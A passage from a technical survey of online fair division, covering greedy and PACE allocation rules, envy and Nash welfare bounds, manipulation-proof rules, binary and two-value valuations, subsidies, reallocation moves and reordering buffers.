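The resulting factor is of order $\log(\lambda n)$. For 1,000 agents whose totals are within a factor of ten of each other, the proven factor is 107, compared with 1,000 for an equal split. If $\lambda$ is unknown too, the algorithm can draw a guess at random from 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, which multiplies the bound by only a further factor of order $(\log\log\lambda)^2$.

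The bound need not depend on the number of agents if their values in the allocation with the highest Nash welfare differ by at most a factor $\mu$. Under this assumption, Huang, Li and colleagues guarantee a factor of order $\log^2\mu$, apart from smaller terms. If each item also has the same value for everyone who wants it, even the plain greedy rule achieves a factor of order $\log\mu$. When $\mu=1$, meaning that the best allocation gives all agents the same value, the greedy rule loses less than a factor of $e$, however many agents there are.

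### Whole items and the market rule PACE

Each item can be given out by lottery instead of divided, but the guarantees above then apply to expected values. Yang, Liao and Kroer (2023), in *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input*, study the plain greedy rule when every item goes whole to one agent, with no lottery and no half set aside. They mainly require that an agent's nonzero values never differ by more than a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, which rules out values that keep tripling. The agents' totals must also grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

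Under these conditions, no agent in a long sequence values another's bundle at more than about $1+2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times its own. For $\varepsilon=1/2$ this is 2.4, and for $\varepsilon=1/10$ it is 5.6. To see where the formula comes from, scale each agent's largest value to 1 and suppose agent 2 ends with $U$. An item goes to agent 1 only if agent 1's ratio is at least as high, so agent 2 values it at no more than $U/u_1$ times what agent 1 does. It also cannot be worth more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as much to agent 2 as to agent 1, or less than $\varepsilon$ times as much if agent 2 wants it at all. Once $u_1$ exceeds $U/\varepsilon$, agent 1 can therefore get nothing more that agent 2 wants. As $u_1$ grows from 0 to that point, agent 2's value for agent 1's bundle can reach at most

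$$\int_0^{\varepsilon U}\frac1\varepsilon\,du + \int_{\varepsilon U}^{U/\varepsilon}\frac Uu\,du = U\left(1+2\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

Yang and colleagues show that some sequences reach this bound, so it is exact for the greedy rule.

Nash welfare is harder to protect. The greedy rule's loss is at most a constant times $(n!)^{(1+\alpha)/n}$ for any $\alpha>0$, where the constant may depend on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$. No deterministic online algorithm can guarantee less than $(n!)^{1/n}$, even if all values are 0 or 1. (Both theorems print the ratio of the two Nash welfares upside down.)

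The adversary for this limit works like the one for unknown totals, but sends more items instead of more valuable ones. Suppose two agents both want the first ten items. One of them gets at most five and wants nothing afterwards, while the other wants the next 1,000 items. The algorithm ends with at best 5 and 1,005, when 10 and 1,000 was possible, so it loses a factor of about $\sqrt2$ in Nash welfare. Bounding the ratio of values makes the loss independent of $T$, but the loss is still of order $n$.

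The greedy rule is closely related to *PACE* ("Pacing According to Current Estimated Utility"), which Gao, Peysakhovich and Kroer published in 2021. Each agent has a budget of artificial money per item and bids its value for the item times a multiplier, and the highest bidder wins. The multiplier is the agent's budget divided by the average value it has received per item that has arrived so far, so an agent that has received little bids more relative to its values. PACE also keeps the multiplier within fixed limits. With equal budgets and no limits, PACE is the same as the greedy rule, because the winner is the agent with the highest ratio of its value for the item to the total value it already holds.

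If items are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agents' average values under PACE converge to those of the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, and envy per item tends to zero. Unlike the budget-adjusting algorithm in the section on random items, PACE does not need to know the distribution. Later work extended these results to distributions that drift or follow a cycle, with an error that depends on how much the distribution changes.

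Yang and colleagues added a guarantee for PACE against an adversary. If every agent's total value for the items is at least $cT$, and the limits on the multiplier are wide enough for $\varepsilon$, $c$ and $n$, then the greedy rule's envy bound also holds for PACE in long sequences, and PACE's Nash welfare is within a factor of $(1+2\ln(1/\varepsilon))/c$ of the best. The second bound follows from the first. If $E$ is the envy factor, agent $i$ values each of the $n$ bundles at no more than $E$ times its own, so its own is worth at least $cT/(nE)$ to it. The agents' values in any allocation sum to at most $T$, so the highest Nash welfare is at most $T/n$, which is $E/c$ times that lower bound.

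Poorly chosen limits on the multiplier can make the allocation unfair. Suppose every agent values every item at the same amount, and this amount is so low that every multiplier stays at its upper limit. All the bids are then equal, and a rule that breaks ties in favour of agent 1 gives agent 1 every item.

Yang and colleagues describe PACE as the first algorithm with guarantees for fixed, drifting and adversarial sequences. In their example of random items, each of ten agents values its own type of item at 1 and all other types at 0.01, and every type is equally likely. PACE learns to give each agent all the items of its own type, while the half-and-half rule gives it at most 55% of them. The guarantee for adversarial sequences is much weaker. In the same example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $c$ is about 0.11, so PACE is guaranteed to lose at most a factor of 94 in Nash welfare, while an equal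 split is guaranteed to lose at most a factor of 10.

### Why the loss is not a factor of n

An allocation whose Nash welfare is within a factor $\Gamma$ of the best is $1/\Gamma$-Pareto efficient, as Banerjee and colleagues point out. If another allocation gave every agent at least $\Gamma$ times as much and someone more than that, its Nash welfare would be over $\Gamma$ times as high. The half-and-half rule is therefore 10.8%-Pareto efficient for 100 agents. The theorem on vanishing envy limits the guarantee to about 1%, but the half-and-half rule can exceed this because it is given the totals and does not have to keep envy low.

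The totals help in the theorem's two-agent sequence, where each agent values its own half of the 1,000 items at 1 each and the other half at 0.1. The half-and-half rule gives agent 1 three quarters of every item in the first half and agent 2 three quarters of every item in the second. Each agent ends with a value of 387.5, compared with 275 under an even split and 500 under the best allocation.

Halfway through, agent 2 envies agent 1 by 25, and this envy grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The rule can allow this because the known totals ensure that most of agent 2's value is still to come.

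The half-and-half rule can also leave envy at the end. Suppose two agents value two items as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The greedy half of item 1 goes to agent 1, and the greedy half of item 2 goes to agent 2. Agent 1 values its own bundle at 0.475 and agent 2's at 0.525. Splitting each item into thousands of small ones doesn't change these values, so the envy stays at 5% of agent 1's total value however long the sequence is.

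## Special cases in which fairness and efficiency meet

The worst-case conflict between low envy and efficiency depends on three features: agents differ in how much they want each item, nobody can compensate those who miss out, and every decision is final. Simple preferences or monetary compensation can restore fairness together with full efficiency, while making decisions less final mainly improves fairness.

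### Items that agents like or dislike

If every value is 0 or 1, any rule that gives each wanted item to someone who wants it is fully efficient, so an algorithm can choose among the interested agents on fairness alone. The Balanced Like rule, which picks at random among the interested agents with the fewest items, is then envy-free ex ante, and its ex post envy is at most 1. Just before agent $j$ received the last of its items that agent $i$ wanted, $i$ held at least as many items as $j$, and $i$ values each of its own items at 1. So $i$ values $j$'s final bundle at most 1 above its own, and the allocation is EF1.

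The table compares three rules when two agents each want all 10,000 items. Online Random Priority draws a single order of the agents at the start and follows it throughout.

| | Like | Balanced Like | Online Random Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy ex ante | none | none | none |
| Average maximum envy ex post | about 80 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Can agents gain by misreporting if they cannot foresee later items? | no | no | no |
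| Can they gain if they can foresee them? | no | yes | no |

The weakness of Balanced Like is that winning an item now lowers an agent's priority for later items. Suppose agents 1 and 2 want items 1 and 3, and agents 1 and 3 want item 2. If agent 1 is truthful, it wins item 1 half the time. Items 2 and 3 then go to rivals who have nothing, so agent 1 ends with one item. If agent 2 wins item 1 instead, a coin toss decides whether agent 1 or agent 3 gets item 2. Agent 1 has an even chance of getting item 3 if it wins the toss and is certain to get it if it loses, so it expects 1.25 items. Averaged over both cases, a truthful agent 1 expects 1.125 items. By declaring no interest in item 1, it ensures that agent 2 gets that item and raises its own expected total to 1.25.

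### Rules that nobody can manipulate

Among rules that give an item only to agents who declare a positive value for it, Aleksandrov and Walsh characterise those under which no agent can gain by misreporting, for any additive values. Under the rules they identify, an agent's chance of getting an item may depend on whether the agent declares a positive value for it, but not on the size of that value or on what the agent declared for earlier items.

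Giving each item to whoever reports the highest value encourages agents to exaggerate, because larger declarations improve their chances. If a mechanism depends on earlier declarations, an agent that foresees a very valuable item could misreport its values for earlier items to improve its chance of getting it. Balanced Like ignores the size of declarations but depends on earlier ones, so agents can manipulate it only if they know something about the future.

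Requiring fairness and efficiency as well leaves only one rule. Among the rules that nobody can manipulate, envy-freeness ex ante requires that all agents who want an item have the same chance of getting it, as under the Like rule. Pareto efficiency ex post requires a priority order that stays fixed for the whole sequence, although a lottery may choose it at the start. If the order could change, agent 2 might get the first of two items that agents 1 and 2 both want, and agent 1 the second. The rule cannot depend on the sizes of their values, so it might make the same allocation when agent 1 values the items at 2 and 1 and agent 2 values them at 1 and 2. Swapping the items would then double both agents' values.

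This is why only Online Random Priority, or an equivalent lottery, meets all these requirements. If a rule must instead be efficient both ex ante and ex post and impossible to manipulate, the only option is a fixed priority order, in which the same agent always comes first.

### Items that add nothing to some bundles

In *Online Fair Allocations with Binary Valuations and Beyond*, Wang and Wei (2025) let an item's value depend on what an agent already has. Each item adds either 0 or 1 to the value of an agent's bundle, and an item that adds 0 still adds 0 after the bundle grows. For example, a charity with one freezer may want one delivery of frozen food but not two.

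One rule keeps the agents in a queue. Each item goes to the first agent in line whose bundle it improves, and that agent then moves to the back. The rule discards an item that improves nobody's bundle. After every item, the allocation achieves at least half of EF1, half of every agent's maximin share and half of the highest social welfare. No deterministic rule that avoids waste can guarantee more than half of any of the three.

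An example with two items shows the loss of welfare. The first item would add 1 to either agent's bundle, and the rule gives it to agent 1. The second is worthless to agent 2 and adds nothing to agent 1's bundle because it duplicates the first. Social welfare is then 1, but it would have been 2 if agent 2 had received the first item and agent 1 the second. This loss comes from not knowing the future and is unrelated to fairness.

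With additive 0/1 values, the queue achieves all three goals in full. If agent $j$ gets two items that agent $i$ wants, $i$ must have received an item between them, because otherwise $i$ would have been ahead of $j$ in the queue when the second one arrived.

Wang and Wei also study chores, which are items that agents would rather not receive but that someone must take. If each chore costs each agent 0 or 1, an online algorithm can achieve EF1 and maximin shares at the lowest possible total cost. (For chores, EF1 lets an agent remove one chore from its own bundle.) The algorithm can do this by giving each chore to an agent who doesn't mind it and spreading the chores that everyone minds evenly. If a chore's cost can instead rise from 0 to 1 as an agent's bundle grows, no deterministic algorithm can keep any of the three measures within a constant factor.

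### Two positive values

Suppose each agent has a low and a high value, both positive, and values every item at one or the other. An algorithm can still guarantee partial fairness, but it cannot also guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the maximum social welfare. For example, suppose two agents both have a low value of 1 and a high value of 100. Item 1 is worth 1 to both. Item 2 is worth 100 to whoever got item 1 and 1 to the other agent. If the same agent gets both items, the other gets nothing, so it has a zero fraction of both EF1 and its maximin share. If each agent gets one item, social welfare is 2, when 101 was possible. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes this fraction arbitrarily small.

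For two agents, Wang and Wei's algorithm guarantees half of EF1 and a third of the maximin share after every item. These are the best possible fractions, but as the example shows, they don't guarantee any level of social welfare.

Amanatidis, Lolos and colleagues (2025), in *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances*, give an algorithm for any number $n$ of agents. It guarantees each agent $1/(2n-1)$ of its maximin share after every item, and no deterministic algorithm can do better. An agent's priority rises as it loses items to others, so it gets at least one of every $2n-1$ items and one of every $3n-2$ that it values highly. The guarantee rises to a quarter of the maximin share once enough items have arrived.

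The same algorithm works for values that vary within limits. If an agent's values lie between 1 and 100, the algorithm can treat those below 10 as 1 and the rest as 10. This understates each value by at most a factor of 10, so the guarantee falls by at most that factor.

If the algorithm knows the next $n-1$ items, a simpler rule keeps the allocation EF2 throughout and EF1 after every $n$ items.

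Allowing a third possible value can remove nearly all of the fairness guarantee. If values can be 1, 10 or 100, Wang and Wei's construction shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee two agents more than a tenth of EF1. This limit approaches zero as the three values get further apart.

### Paying agents not to envy

If money is available, an algorithm can give every item to the agent who values it most and still leave nobody envious. Kulkarni, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Online Fair Division With Subsidy*, study how much money this takes. Agent $i$ receives a bundle $A_i$ and a payment $p_i \ge 0$, and there is no envy if

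$$v_i(A_i) + p_i \ge v_i(A_j) + p_j$$

for every pair of agents.

Payments can remove envy only if no exchange of whole bundles among the agents would raise social welfare, the sum of their values. Suppose payments have removed all envy, and the agents then exchange bundles, each with its payment attached. No agent gains, because none preferred another's bundle and payment to their own. The total of the payments stays the same, so the sum of the agents' values cannot rise.

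This condition is also sufficient. It means that the total envy around any cycle of agents is at most zero, where a preference for one's own bundle counts as negative envy. We can then pay each agent the largest total envy along any chain of agents that starts with it. If $i$ envies $j$ by some amount, $i$'s payment is at least that amount plus $j$'s payment, as the inequality requires.

With additive values, giving each item to whoever values it most preserves the condition that no exchange of bundles increases total value. Each new item raises the total value of the current allocation by the highest value any agent has for it, and raises the total after any exchange by at most that much.

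As the second section showed, this rule lets agent 2's envy reach 5,000 after 10,000 items if agent 1 values each item at 1 and agent 2 values each at 1/2. Paying agent 2 that amount removes the envy, and agent 1 still prefers its items to the money. The allocation has the highest social welfare, but the required payment grows by 1/2 with every item.

A cheaper option here is for the agents to take turns, starting with agent 1. Agent 2 then never needs more than 1/2. Exchanging bundles would never raise social welfare, because agent 1 always has at least as many items as agent 2. But social welfare falls from 10,000 to 7,500.

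An adversary can remove the cheaper option. Consider these items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Agent 2 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Agent 1 must get item 1. If agent 2 got item 2, social welfare would be 1.88, and swapping bundles would raise it to 1.89. If agent 1 got the first two items and agent 2 got the third, swapping bundles would raise social welfare from 2.86 to 2.87. So agent 1 must get all three items, and agent 2 needs a payment of 2.83, almost the full value of three items.

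In general, if no item is worth more than 1, total payments of $T(n-1)$ are always enough, and an adversary can force any online algorithm to pay almost that much. For ten agents and 10,000 items, this is 90,000. If all the items were known in advance, 9 would be enough, by a 2020 theorem of Brustle and colleagues.

Simpler values need much less money:

| Values, all at most 1 | Total payment needed, at most | For ten agents |
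|---|---|---|
| Any additive values | $T(n-1)$ | $9T$ |
| At most $k$ different values per agent | $n^2k^n$ | 102,400 if $k=2$ |
| Each item worth the same to everyone who wants it | $n(n-1)/2$ | 45 |
| All agents have the same values | $n-1$ | 9 |

Only the bound for $k$ values may be improvable. It comes from a rule that groups items together if each agent values them all the same. Agents then take turns receiving items from each group, starting with the agent who values those items most. This is the same turn-taking as in the earlier example, and it loses social welfare in the same way.

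The bound of $n(n-1)/2$ on the total subsidy holds without any loss of efficiency, and it covers all 0/1 values. The rule gives each item to the interested agent whose bundle is worth least so far. For 0/1 values, this is Balanced Like with any way of breaking ties. Ten agents can therefore have full efficiency and no envy with a total subsidy of at most 45, however many items arrive.

When values are not additive, payments sometimes cannot remove envy. Suppose agent 1 never values a bundle at more than 0.9, and agent 2 never at more than 1. Item 1 is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.8 to agent 2, so it must go to agent 1. Item 2 is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2. If agent 1 also gets item 2, social welfare is 0.9, and exchanging bundles would raise it to 1. If agent 2 gets item 2, social welfare is 1.4, and an exchange would raise it to 1.7. No payments can therefore remove envy in either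 case, even if the algorithm knows both limits in advance. Kulkarni, Mehta and colleagues prove that payments can also fail when each item adds 0 or 1 to a bundle's value, whether items duplicate or complement each other. But if each agent counts only the $k$ best items in a bundle, payments can still remove envy, and they never exceed $k(n-1)$ in total.

### Moving items after the fact

Some allocations are provisional. For example, a university can move a microscope from one department to another when new equipment arrives. *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* (He, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) counts how many such moves an algorithm needs to keep the allocation EF1 after each item arrives.

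For two agents, one move per item is enough. The algorithm keeps an imaginary division in which each agent has at least half of the total value, by its own values, and at most one item is split. The agent with the larger part of the split item holds all of it in the actual allocation. When a new item arrives, the algorithm splits it in half and then trades fractions between the agents until at most one item remains split.

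Suppose agent 1 values items $a$ and $b$ at 2 and 4, and agent 2 values both at 4. When $a$ arrives, each agent gets an imaginary half. The tie goes to agent 1, who receives the item. When $b$ arrives, the algorithm splits it in half and then trades agent 1's half of $a$ for three eighths of $b$, which raises both agents' values by 0.5. Agent 1 now has seven eighths of $b$, so it receives $b$, and $a$ moves to agent 2. Only the previously split item can change hands, so at most one item moves per arrival. The allocation is EF1 because removing the split item takes at least half of it from its holder's imaginary share and at most half from the other agent's.

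An adversary can force at least one move for every six items by sending them in three pairs. The first item in each pair is worth 1 to both agents. The second is worth 1 to the agent who got the first and 1/4 to the other. Without moves, EF1 requires the agents to split each pair, so the agent who missed the first item gets one it values at 1/4, and its envy rises by 3/4. After three pairs, this has happened to one agent at least twice. Its envy then exceeds the value of any single item, which violates EF1. The adversary makes each block of six items 14 times as valuable as the last so that earlier surpluses don't matter.

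If the algorithm knows all the values and their order in advance, it needs no moves for two agents, but for three or more, some sequences still require a number of moves proportional to $T$. Without advance information, the best method He and colleagues give uses at most $2T^{3/2}$ moves, or two million for 10,000 items. Agents pick in turns from a large pile of old items and in reverse order from a small pile of recent ones, and the method merges the piles only every $\sqrt T$ items. He and colleagues conjecture that a number of moves proportional to $T$ is enough.

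These figures are for EF1 alone. With unlimited moves, the algorithm could also restore efficiency by switching after each item to the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, which is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. In the worst case, this could mean moving nearly every item after each arrival, or about 50 million moves in total for 10,000 items.

### Holding a few items back

Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers*, let the algorithm store a limited number of items, as a food bank with a small storeroom could, and allocate them in any order. If each of $n$ agents assigns at most $k$ different values to items, room for $(n-1)k$ items is enough to keep the allocation EF1 at every step, however many items arrive. For ten agents with five values each, that is 45 items. Until the stream ends, the allocation is also fully envy-free after every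 $n$ allocations.

When the store is full and another item arrives, the algorithm looks for a way to give each agent one of its favourites among the items under consideration. Handing these out creates no envy. If too many agents want the same items, the algorithm ignores those items for now and tries again with the rest.

For two agents, the search fails only if both have the same single favourite. Ignoring that item moves both agents down at least one of their $k$ levels of value. If the search fails $k-1$ times, two of the $k+1$ available items remain, and both agents value them at their lowest level, so either agent can take either one. For example, if three items are worth 5, 1 and 1 to both agents, each agent gets an item worth 1, and the item worth 5 is held until it can be matched. With more agents, each failed search sets aside fewer items than the number of agents it moves down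 a level, so the items never run out.

Being able to store items and hand them out in a different order matters more than seeing future items. For two agents with three values, no deterministic algorithm can always maintain EF1 without a store, even if it sees everything except the last three items from the start. With $n$ agents and $k$ different values, if the algorithm may hand out several stored items at once, a store that holds one item fewer than $(n-1)k$ lets an adversary create envy in at least half of the updates. If it must hand them out one at a time, the known lower bound on the store's size is only of order $\sqrt k$. With 603 different values, for example, a store that holds ten items cannot guarantee two agents any fixed fraction of EF1.

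Storing items improves efficiency much less than fairness. On the earlier sequence of 1,000 items, where each of two agents values its own half at 1 per item and the other half at 0.1, the algorithm needs room for two items. The items available at any time all look the same, so it divides each half of the sequence equally between the agents. Each agent ends with about 55% of what was possible, as under random allocation.

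Storing more items would not change this in the long run if the number stored is fixed. If no item is worth more than 1, handing out $b$ stored items can reduce envy by at most $b$. Once $T$ is far larger than $b$, an algorithm with vanishing envy must still divide each part of the sequence almost equally, and the limit of $1/n+\varepsilon$ on efficiency applies.
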